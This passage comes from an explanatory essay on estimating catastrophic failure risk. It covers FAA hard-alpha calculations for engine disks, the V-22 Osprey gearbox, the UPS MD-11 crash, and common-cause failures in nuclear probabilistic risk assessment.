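where a is the crack's radius, N is the number of flights and ΔK is the range of *stress intensity*, a measure of how hard the load pulls at the crack's edge. For a circular crack deep in the metal, the standard formula is K = 2σ√(a/π), where σ is the stress. As the crack grows, K rises, and the crack grows faster. The disk breaks when K reaches 64.5 MPa√m.

The table applies these inputs to flaws of five sizes. The last column assumes a circular crack deep in the metal at 572 MPa.

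| Diameter of flaw | Flaws at least this large per million pounds | Share of test disks with such a flaw | Flights until a flaw of this size breaks the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 mm | 59 | 1 in 60 | 270,000 |
| 0.3 mm | 6 | 1 in 600 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 mm | 0.5 | 1 in 7,200 | 20,000 |
| 2.8 mm | 0.016 | 1 in 220,000 | 5,900 |
| 9 mm | 0.0035 | 1 in 1 million | 1,300 |

About 1 disk in 60 contains some hard alpha, but nearly all of these disks will be retired long before they would break. The dangerous flaws are about 0.9 mm or larger. Even these grow slowly at first. A 0.9 mm flaw takes about 10,000 flights to double in diameter, then grows more than tenfold in the remaining 10,000.

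In the last step, the manufacturer adds up the chances of failure in all the zones and divides the total by the number of flights in the disk's life. If the whole test disk carried the highest stress, the table would give about 1 failure in 7,200 disks, or 7 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Most of the metal carries less stress, and the FAA's full calculation gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. At that rate, about 1 disk in 26,000 would burst before retirement.

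The method mixes worst-case and average inputs, so its result is neither a worst case nor a plain forecast. Manufacturers must assume that every flaw acts as a sharp crack from the first flight, lies at the worst angle to the stress, and sits in the worst place in its zone. They aren't allowed to count surface treatments that slow cracks. But they use average rates of crack growth and the average chance that an inspector finds a flaw of a given size. In its first version of the method, the FAA calls the result a relative risk, suitable for comparing designs that use the same inputs, because the calculation can't include everything that affects the actual number of failures.

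### Targets that manufacturers could reach

The FAA allows hard alpha to break each titanium component at most once per billion flights, or 10⁻⁹ per *flight cycle*. The limit for all of an engine's critical titanium rotating parts together is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so at most five of them could be at the component limit.

The component target differs from the similar-looking one for aircraft systems. It is set per flight rather than per hour, covers only one kind of flaw in one metal, and counts every burst, whether or not the aircraft crashes. The earlier fleet of 1,000 aircraft would make 30 million three-hour flights over 30 years. If each aircraft had two engines exactly at the limit, the expected number of bursts from hard alpha would be 0.3.

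The FAA also chose these targets differently from British regulators, who began with a tolerable rate of accidents and divided it among failure conditions. For hard alpha, the FAA considered only levels of risk that were "technologically achievable", and expected the targets to reduce the failure rate by a factor of 3 to 10 compared with rotors of the 1990s. A target chosen this way reflects what good manufacturers can do, but doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. The FAA seems aware of this, since it tells manufacturers not to use compliance as a reason to reject a process or inspection that could reduce the number of flaws.

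The test disk's risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ is too high. To reduce it, a manufacturer could lower the stress, change the material, improve the factory's inspections, shorten the disk's life or inspect the disk in service. One ultrasonic inspection of every disk after 10,000 flights reduces the risk to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still too high.

At the highest stress, only about 6% of the flaws that break the disk within 20,000 flights do so in the first 10,000, before the inspection. Most failures would therefore come after the inspection, but it prevents only about a quarter of the total, so it must miss most of the dangerous cracks.

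In another FAA example, inspectors examine the disk when a workshop first takes the engine fully apart, after 9,000 flights on average. The calculated risk is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. If inspectors also halve the ultrasonic echo strength at which they reject a disk, the risk falls to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the disk passes, 1% below the limit.

The calculation isn't precise enough to make a 1% margin meaningful. When many manufacturers ran the test case with identical inputs, their results averaged 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ without an inspection, and the FAA accepts anything from 1.27 to 1.93 × 10⁻⁹. With the inspection at 10,000 flights, the acceptable range is 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.53 × 10⁻⁹, which extends above and below the target. Two companies could therefore analyse the same disk correctly, with one passing it and the other failing it.

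Frequent inspection has its own risks. In industry records, maintenance mistakes caused about as many uncontained failures, in which debris escapes the engine, as flaws in materials and manufacturing did. The FAA prefers that mechanics inspect disks when an engine is already apart for another reason. If disks reach the workshop too rarely, a manufacturer can set a "soft-time" limit. In the FAA's example, after 12,300 flights mechanics must inspect the disk the next time they remove the section of the engine that contains it, but they do not have to remove the engine just for the inspection.

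### Titanium since 1990

According to the FAA, no titanium rotor part has cracked or fractured because of hard alpha since 1990. The Aerospace Industries Association's *In-Service Ultrasonic Inspections for Turbine Engine, Life-Limited Rotating Parts* (2026) says only that no titanium part made from metal melted since 1990 has cracked or fractured because of a subsurface flaw formed during melting. If hard alpha had cracked a disk since 1990 but the disk's metal was melted earlier, that would contradict the FAA's claim but not the association's.

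The calculation can't explain most of this record. It appeared in 2001, eleven years after the record began, and applied only to new designs. Both organisations also credit cleaner metal and better ultrasonic inspection, which are the more likely causes in the early years. The calculation may still have helped by showing manufacturers where such improvements would prevent the most failures.

The record also covers only one kind of flaw. The association mentions a fan hub that failed because of texturing, in which many grains of titanium line up in the same direction and weaken the metal. An in-service ultrasonic inspection would not have prevented the failure, because it happened before the hub's first visit to a workshop.

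The FAA has extended the method gradually. Its *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, Advisory Circular 33.70-5, applies the method to damage from cutting the slots that hold the blades in titanium and nickel disks. The target is 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all the blade slots of a component over its service life. This equals 10⁻⁹ per flight for a disk that retires after 20,000 flights, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight for one that retires after 5,000.

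### Nickel and powder metal

The turbine disks behind an engine's combustion chamber get too hot for titanium, so manufacturers make them from nickel alloys. On 28 October 2016, one of these disks burst in the right engine of American Airlines Flight 383, a Boeing 767 that was accelerating for take-off at Chicago. The disk broke into at least four pieces. One went through the right wing, passed over the fuselage and landed in a warehouse about 900 metres away (Flight Safety Foundation (2016)).

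The cracks had started at a cluster of microscopic oxide particles below the surface. The NTSB concluded that inspectors most likely could not have found the cluster when the disk was new, or later with the methods then in use. But investigators also found that the cracks had grown slowly. The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) reports that an ultrasonic inspection when the disk was last in the workshop would probably have revealed them, but the rules did not require one. In 2018 the FAA made such inspections mandatory for turbine disks in engines of this type.

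There were other accidents like this one. The Aerospace Industries Association surveyed its members about nickel disks made by casting and forging, and they reported 25 parts with cracks from melting flaws and 6 that had fractured. Workshops had taken only one of the six fully apart after a crack formed. They checked its surface with dye and electric currents but missed the crack because it had not yet reached the surface. The manufacturer was certain that ultrasound would have found it.

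Large turbine disks are especially hard to check from the outside because much of their metal lies far from any surface. In one manufacturer's simulations, flaws that started below the surface accounted for 70% of the risk in the turbine disks of large airliner engines a quarter of the way through their lives. For the same engines' compressor parts, the share was 20% to 30%. The association therefore recommends inspecting large turbine disks with ultrasound each time a workshop fully disassembles one.

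Manufacturers now make many turbine disks from compressed nickel powder, which avoids some of the flaws of cast metal but can contain foreign particles. In 2023, Pratt & Whitney had to recall engines of the Airbus A320neo family because contaminated powder might have weakened their disks. The association distinguishes the particles that normally occur in the powder from "rogue" contamination that nobody knew about at the design stage. A calculation like the one for hard alpha can include only the normal particles, which manufacturers can count. The association adds that the chance of finding rogue contamination in an inspection is hard to quantify.

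Even careful inspection of new disks would not catch every flaw. One manufacturer examined about 1,300 powder-metal nickel disks that had been in service and found four with cracks that an inspection of the new disk would probably have missed. These four were between a third and half of the way through their permitted lives, and at least one would probably have broken before reaching its limit. One failure in 1,300 disks is nearly 40 times the lifetime risk that the FAA allows hard alpha to cause in a titanium disk with a life of 20,000 flights. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but it is a reason not to assume that nickel disks share titanium's good record.

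### Gear steel in the V-22 Osprey

On 29 November 2023, the left rotor gearbox of a US Air Force V-22 Osprey tiltrotor aircraft failed off the coast of Japan after a gear cracked, and all eight people on board died. Investigators could not establish why the gear cracked, but they suspected an *inclusion*, a speck of foreign material in the steel.

Bell, which designed the gearboxes, and the navy office in charge of the Osprey had known about inclusions in this steel since 2011. According to The Air Current, which reviewed Bell's unpublished assessments, engineers found no fault in the suppliers' processes that they could correct, and the inclusions were too small for inspectors to find. So they estimated the risk by taking the rate of inclusion-related cracks from service records and adjusting it for the weight of the critical gears, because a heavier gear is more likely to contain an inclusion.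 In 2014 they halved the result, assuming that half of the time the failing gear would shed metal chips, a sensor would warn the crew, and the pilot would land safely.

The estimates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per flight hour, at least 100 times the rate that the FAA permits for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. By August 2024 the fleet had flown more than 700,000 hours, enough for about a 7% chance of at least one such failure at the lower rate and 50% at 10⁻⁶. If an inclusion did cause the crash, the crash is fully consistent with the higher estimates.

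The risk also depended on where the aircraft flew. Over open water, a crew can't land immediately, so a damaged gearbox has more time to fail completely. In 2020, Bell assumed that navy Ospreys would spend 80% of their flight time over open water, which raised their estimated rate to nearly 8 per million hours. A later assessment halved the assumed share. A single average for all Ospreys would have hidden the much higher risk to navy crews.

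The weakest assumption was that pilots would land promptly after a chip warning. In the decade before the crash, inclusions had caused ten other failures in flight, and each time the crew received a warning and landed safely. But the flight manual left much of the decision to the pilot, and few people outside the programme office had seen Bell's assessments. The crew off Japan received repeated warnings, flew on, and crashed 49 minutes after the first one. As with Boeing's assumption about MCAS, engineers had based a risk estimate on a response that crews did not always make.

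The Air Force now tells crews to land as soon as practical after the first warning and as soon as possible after the second, and to stay within 30 minutes of a landing place. These rules bring pilots' actions closer to the assumptions in Bell's calculation, but they don't reduce the impurities in the steel.

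## The MD-11 engine mount defect that was judged harmless

Bell treated a broken gear in the Osprey as a possible catastrophe when it estimated the risk, but Boeing decided that a broken bearing in the engine mounts of the MD-11, a three-engine jet, would not endanger a flight. Mechanics kept finding broken bearings for years, and neither Boeing nor the FAA treated the number as alarming. On 4 November 2025 an MD-11 with a broken bearing lost an engine on take-off, and 15 people died.

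### UPS flight 2976

UPS flight 2976, a cargo flight, was leaving Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. As the nose lifted, the left engine came off together with its *pylon*, the structure that holds the engine under the wing. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet, hit the roof of a warehouse and crashed into industrial buildings beyond the airport. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists 14 dead, three crew members and 11 people on the ground. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), gave a later total of 15 in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, including a person who died of their injuries 51 days after the crash.

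Two metal lugs at the back of the pylon are bolted together, and each has a hole through it. A single bearing sits in both holes, and a bolt through the bearing joins the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called a *race*, which has a grease groove around its inside surface.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around the entire edge of this groove. They had spread across about 75% of the fracture surface before the remaining metal gave way and the race split into two rings. Both lugs also had fatigue cracks and broke.

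The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the investigation was still open on the first anniversary. The broken parts are good evidence that the race failed first, then the lugs, and that the engine then detached, but the board has not yet decided how much each organisation's actions contributed.

### Why Boeing thought the lugs would hold

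Boeing became responsible for the MD-11 when it bought the aircraft's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), an account of the NTSB's two-day hearing in May 2026, dates the first report of a broken bearing race to 2002. The break had bent one of the lugs and left a 0.032-inch gap between them. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the lugs at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing reviewed the event as a safety issue, and the company no longer has its analysis.

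In September 2007, mechanics working for another airline found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. This time Boeing's internal safety board did review the problem, and it concluded that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail. It gave the FAA three reasons:

- a crack in a lug would hardly grow;
- if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine;
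- mechanics would notice the damage, because general and detailed visual inspections took place every 60 months on alternating schedules, so that someone looked at the mount every 30 months.

None of these reasons was sound once a race had broken. How fast a crack grows depends on the load, and a broken race changes how the lugs share that load. Under the crack-growth formula for the FAA's titanium test disk, a crack grows nearly five times as fast if the stress rises by half. The formula would have different constants for the lugs, but fatigue cracks in metals generally grow much faster as stress rises.

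The second lug was a weak backup because both lugs held the same bearing. A broken bearing race could damage both, which is a common-cause failure. In the wreckage, the aft lug had fatigue cracks at both places where it broke, and the forward lug had them at one.

UPS did not inspect as often as Boeing had assumed. Mechanics did both visual inspections on the accident aircraft on 28 October 2021, four years before it crashed, and UPS's programme did not require either again for 72 months.

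Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the reviewers in 2007 had not been told that a lug had cracked, which was evidence against Boeing's conclusion. She thought their decision might well have been different if they had.

Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, says that McDonnell Douglas had already called the failure of this kind of race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin (*A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 1979, a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, had lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators blamed that accident on damage during maintenance, when workers used a forklift to reinstall the engine. Guzzetti says the airline had removed the engine to inspect this bearing. If he is right about the bulletin, Boeing later gave a milder rating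 to a fault that the original designer had considered dangerous.

### Four failures and a reassuring letter

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and wrote to airlines about the problem in May 2008 and again in February 2011. In the 2011 letter, it reported four broken races on three aircraft and stated that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It did not mention damage to the lugs in either letter.

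Boeing recommended the new bearing only when mechanics found the existing one unserviceable, and even then airlines could install another of the old design. It sent the information as a *service letter*. Manufacturers typically use service letters for routine updates and service bulletins for more serious matters. UPS reviewed both letters and decided that its maintenance programme did not need to change.

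Four broken races without a lost engine were very weak evidence for Boeing's view. If a broken race led to the loss of the engine half the time, four in a row would still end safely about 6% of the time. With so few cases, the judgement rested almost entirely on the analysis of the lugs. The record was also too favourable, because mechanics who found and replaced a broken race ended the lugs' exposure to the uneven load.

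### How the rating removed the failure target

Structural parts such as lugs are classified by whether they are *principal structural elements*, not by the severity ladder that regulators apply to aircraft systems. A part is a principal structural element if it carries a significant share of the loads and its failure could be catastrophic. The manufacturer must show that such a part is damage tolerant, and either inspections must find cracks or a life limit must remove the part from service before cracks become dangerous.

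Rohr, which supplied the MD-11's pylons, classified the lugs as principal structural elements during development but left the bearing out. No rule then limited how often a race could break. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness at the hearing said the bearing should have been included because a broken bearing can make the lugs more prone to fatigue, even though it does not directly break them. Rohr's classification reflected the immediate effect of a broken bearing but did not account for the fatigue that could follow if the aircraft kept flying.

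After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found broken races on three, which makes 4 in 27 counting the accident aircraft. If all 27 had flown about as long as that aircraft, roughly 93,000 hours each, races had broken about 1.6 times per million flight hours. The limits for aircraft systems don't restrict the rate of failures with no safety effect. Under those limits, this rate would be acceptable for a major failure condition, 16 times too high for a hazardous one and 1,600 times too high for a catastrophic one.

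A broken race doesn't always lead to the loss of an engine, so it would be fairer to apply the catastrophic limit to the whole sequence. But if about one aircraft in seven is flying with a broken race, the lugs on those aircraft could fail at most about 7 times per billion hours for the fleet to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody had shown that the lugs were close to that reliable, and the rating made it seem unnecessary to ask.

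### Ten failures that nobody added up

NTSB staff eventually found ten earlier cases of broken races on MD-11s, which seem to include the four in Boeing's 2011 letter. Airlines had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, so neither organisation could have counted all ten from its own files. They had reported only two to both, and one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to neither.

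The harmless rating also affected how Boeing handled later reports. When a race broke on a UPS aircraft, Boeing added the event to its 2007 case instead of opening a new one, which its agreement with the FAA allowed at the time. Under the current process, similar events would produce separate cases, and several of them could prompt the FAA to investigate. Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations at Boeing, testified that he did not know how his predecessors had decided which events to report, but that all of the events would be reportable today.

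AVweb's coverage of the first day of the NTSB hearing describes inconsistent part names and codes in the FAA's records, which made trends harder to find. FAA officials also testified that four reports spread over years would not have revealed a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*.

That view sets the threshold far too high for a part whose failure is catastrophic, though it is reasonable for one whose failure is a nuisance. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of failures across UPS's 27 aircraft in their 2.5 million flight hours would have been 0.0025, so a single report would have been strong evidence that something was wrong with the part or the calculation. The number of reports that should cause alarm therefore depends on the severity rating, and if that rating is too low, people can dismiss the very reports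 that should lead them to correct it.

Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. Roughly half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. The agency can't investigate every broken part with equal care, so it needs a way to rank them by severity. But it could check some of the ratings against physical evidence, and a bent or cracked lug next to a supposedly harmless broken bearing was a good reason to check.

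### A later inspection for the lugs

The lugs did have the strict classification, and it could have prevented the accident. Mechanics had to examine them with equipment that can reveal cracks too small to see. The first such inspection was due after 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise this threshold to 29,260 flights, as part of a request that covered 104 structural elements of the MD-11. The FAA agreed to the request, which was partly meant to let airlines combine large maintenance jobs and keep aircraft out of service for less time.

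Boeing supported the request with a fatigue-life calculation from the aircraft's original certification. But races had already broken far earlier than either threshold. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, lists five cases between 2002 and 2009, on aircraft with 6,058 to 13,650 flights. The FAA relied on Boeing for the data. At the hearing, Homendy objected that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

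The accident aircraft had made 21,043 flights. Under the original threshold, mechanics would have examined its lugs at least 1,143 flights earlier, or about two years before the crash at the aircraft's average rate of use. The new threshold meant the examination was not due for more than 8,000 further flights. Investigators have not established when the lugs began to crack, so it isn't certain that the earlier inspection would have saved the aircraft. But it was the only scheduled check designed to find such cracks, and the extension removed it during the years when it was most likely to matter.

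The same gap in the analysis explains both the bearing's rating and the later threshold. Engineers treated the bearing as harmless because the lugs were strong, but calculated the lugs' life without allowing for a broken bearing.

### Boeing, UPS and the FAA

The organisations agree on most of the facts but disagree about who should have acted on them. In its submission to the NTSB, Boeing says it judged the failure on the information it had at the time, recommended better inspections and added a procedure for them to the maintenance manual. It stresses that airlines are responsible for their own maintenance programmes (Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026)).

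UPS replies that Boeing called the issue harmless and never added the new procedure to the planning document airlines use to build their schedules. The contractor that inspected the aircraft in 2021 blames UPS's instructions. It says UPS asked its mechanics to look for corrosion but not for signs of a failed bearing, according to WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

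UPS has the better argument about the rating, because only Boeing knew that lugs had bent and cracked on several aircraft, and it left this out of its letters. UPS's other main argument is that a race can break without moving, so mechanics may see nothing wrong. This helps its case less, because if it is true, the inspection that Boeing recommended might have missed the fault even if Boeing had made it compulsory. But after the crash, mechanics found displaced races on three other UPS aircraft, so a search for them would have caught at least some failures and might have shown how common they were.

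UPS retired its MD-11s, but FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026, after the FAA approved closer inspections and a redesigned bearing. Airlines must replace the new bearing every 4,000 flights, even if no one has seen its race move. That interval is about two-thirds of the age at which the earliest of Konopka's five cases was found.

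## Backup systems that fail together in nuclear reactors

The two lugs that held the MD-11's engine were meant to back each other up, but both held the same bearing. Nuclear reactors depend on backups much more heavily. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling, and designers duplicate most of the cooling equipment. Analysts estimate how often all the duplicates would fail at once by combining the failure rates of many components. The estimate depends largely on what those components have in common, which is hard to measure.

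### From component failures to core damage

In *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it, analysts first list *initiating events*, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each will occur. For each event they draw an *event tree*, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Some branches end safely, while others end in *core damage*, which means the fuel could release enough radioactive material to significantly affect public health if the material escaped.

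Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. If the emergency generators fail in one in 1,000 of these outages, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in 10, this sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. Analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the *core damage frequency*, stated per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

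The probability at each branch comes from a fault tree, which aircraft engineers also use. A pump might fail to deliver water because its motor does not start (6 times in 10,000), a valve sticks (3 in 10,000) or a circuit breaker stays open (1 in 10,000). Any one of these faults is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets 1 in 1,000. If the plant has two such pumps and needs only one, the analyst multiplies the pumps' failure probabilities.

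The failure rates of single components are fairly well known. Analysts derive them from operating records, and NRC studies found that the values in earlier probabilistic risk assessments generally agreed with later experience. Multiplying them to estimate the chance that several components fail together is much less reliable, because it assumes that the failures are independent.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

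If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a flooded room or a mechanic who reassembles both pumps wrongly. These shared causes will disable both pumps once in 20,000 demands (5% of 1 in 1,000), so the pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent.

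Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If each of n identical pumps fails with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. Adding pumps shrinks only the second term.

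| Identical pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

A third pump would make the system a thousand times more reliable if the pumps failed independently, but it reduces the failure rate by less than 2% if 5% of their failures are shared. Halving the shared failures of the original two pumps would nearly halve the rate at which both fail. A designer could try to do this by putting the pumps in separate rooms, buying them from different manufacturers, or choosing pumps that work on different principles. Using different pumps helps only to the extent that their designs differ. Separately written programs, for example, can contain the same errors, and copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses.

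Analysts estimate β as the share of recorded failures that disabled several components at once. If 10 of 200 pump failures did, the estimate is 5%. A single plant has too few failures for a useful estimate, so analysts pool records from many plants, even though those plants differ in layout, suppliers and maintenance. The pooled estimate is still rough, because 10 shared failures in 200 are compatible with a β from about 2.4% to 9%.

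Showing that shared causes are negligible is harder still. For their contribution to be one in a million, β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, would have to be 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3,000 recorded failures with none shared, and pumps this reliable would need about three million demands to fail that many times.

The model can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every pump. If one in three of the causes that disabled two pumps left a third pump working, adding that pump would reduce the failure rate by about one-third. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide to using PRA in licensing decisions, gives the choice of common-cause model as an example of an uncertainty that better data on individual components will not remove.

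### The Reactor Safety Study

The first probabilistic risk assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began it in 1972. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Hanauer, an official who supported the project but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

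WASH-1400 estimated about one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻³ per year for a fleet of 100 reactors. The NRC's press release said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

After a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the use of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more. But they concluded that WASH-1400 had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its probabilities. They found that data were often inadequate, that the study could not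 properly quantify common-cause failures, and that some of its statistical methods were wrong.

The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities themselves were too high or too low, because nobody knew how to weigh two opposing errors in WASH-1400. WASH-1400 underestimated how well operators could improvise during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous, but its treatment of common-cause failures probably made them look safer.

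Science Applications, Inc., a research company, disagreed about the probabilities. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low, but also concludes that the error bars were 13 times too small. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty. Critics and defenders therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, even though they disagreed about the size of the risk.

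In January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement saying that the commission did not regard WASH-1400's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still supported wider use of the method, and allowed its staff to use the study's figures to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage after a valve stuck open and operators misread the leak. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and its ranking of dangers had been more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the importance of those dangers.

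### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks around some cables. The candle set fire to the foam seal around them, and the fire spread along cables that served several safety systems. Some of these cables ran closer together than the design rules allowed.

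The reactor had eleven relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough for pumps to add cooling water. Seven failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. The crew could then supply water only with a pump that was designed for another purpose and was too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

If the eleven valves had failed independently, all of them would have failed together only once in 2,048 tries, even if each failed half the time. But the last four ran on compressed air from the same tank, and they stopped working when the tank ran out.

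WASH-1400 missed this cause in its analysis of the fire. It estimated how likely the last four valves were to have failed earlier, when the reactor was boiling off water faster. It assumed a constant failure rate, used the observed time of five and a half hours as the mean time to failure, and calculated a 63% chance of earlier failure. Lewis's group objected that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of fuel would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 on the next. The valves had failed when their air ran out, so predicting the failure required knowing how much air the tank held.

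The reviewers also pointed out that independent safeguards give people a chance to learn. If an accident requires three safeguards to fail and each fails one time in 100, all three fail once in a million. For every such accident, the first two will have failed together about 100 times, giving operators about 100 warnings. A fire or flood can disable all three without those warnings.

In 1978 the group therefore recommended defending plants directly against events that can disable many systems at once, including fires, earthquakes, massive electrical failures, floods and tsunamis. WASH-1400 had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, but the group was not convinced that fire's contribution was negligible. After Browns Ferry, analysts developed detailed fire models and used them in studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants.

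### The NRC's guideline values

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses two values when a plant owner asks to change the terms of its licence on the basis of a probabilistic risk assessment. They are a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a *large early release* frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. In a large early release, radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate or take shelter effectively. A fleet of 100 reactors at these values would be expected to have 0.4 core damage accidents and 0.04 large early releases over 40 years.

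A rate of 10⁻⁴ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the FAA's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. But the nuclear figure combines all the causes in the analysis, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

Neither value is a strict limit. If a proposed change would raise the core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The corresponding thresholds for a large early release are ten times lower.

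The NRC compares these values with the mean of a plant's estimated frequency, so a plant can pass even if its true frequency might be too high. In one of the NRC's examples, analysts are 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The median is 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, well within the guideline, yet there is a 5% chance that the true value exceeds 10⁻⁴. NRC staff considered adding a second test based on the 90th percentile, but chose to use only the mean. The possibility of high frequencies does raise the mean, which is nearly three times the median here, but the mean can't reflect causes that the analysts left out.

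For that reason, the NRC requires more than a low calculated frequency. Owners must also preserve *defence in depth*, a series of separate layers that prevent accidents, contain radioactive material and protect people nearby. This includes keeping adequate protection against common-cause failures. Like the FAA's single-failure rule, this requirement protects against mistakes in the calculation.

These rules may soon change. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations and guidance (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The changes proposed so far would expand the role of PRA. According to Power Magazine, a package the NRC issued in July 2026 includes risk-based alternatives to older prescriptive requirements. In *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the lawyer Tison Campbell explains a new, voluntary route to a licence in which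 applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC relies on PRA to decide which equipment is important for safety. Errors in modelling shared causes will matter more under such rules.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded the site. The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators working. Three reactors lost cooling and suffered core damage, the first after about 4 hours and the others after about 42 and 77 hours.

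Extra generators of the same kind in the same low places would have made little difference. Higher ground, watertight rooms or a taller sea wall could have protected many of them. Analysts knew in principle that a flood could disable many generators at once, but the NRC considers the analysis of tsunamis and some other external hazards less mature than the analysis of failures inside a plant.

A frequency per reactor-year also doesn't show whether accidents cluster. If a tsunami causes core damage in three neighbouring reactors once in 3,000 years, each reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 3,000 per year. Three reactors that failed at the same rate for unrelated reasons would have the same average, but would almost never fail together. This makes a large difference to the people who have to evacuate and the crews who have to control all three reactors.

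### Calculated frequencies and the historical record

After Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of past accidents by the years that reactors had operated. The table gives three of the results that the NRC collected, along with the NRC's own estimate for the United States.

| Reactors | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, broad count | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
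| All power reactors, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Boiling water reactors with the same general types of containment as Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| US light water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The calculated frequencies are much lower. PRAs for 61 US reactors gave values from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The observed worldwide frequency, excluding doubtful cases, is eight times that average.

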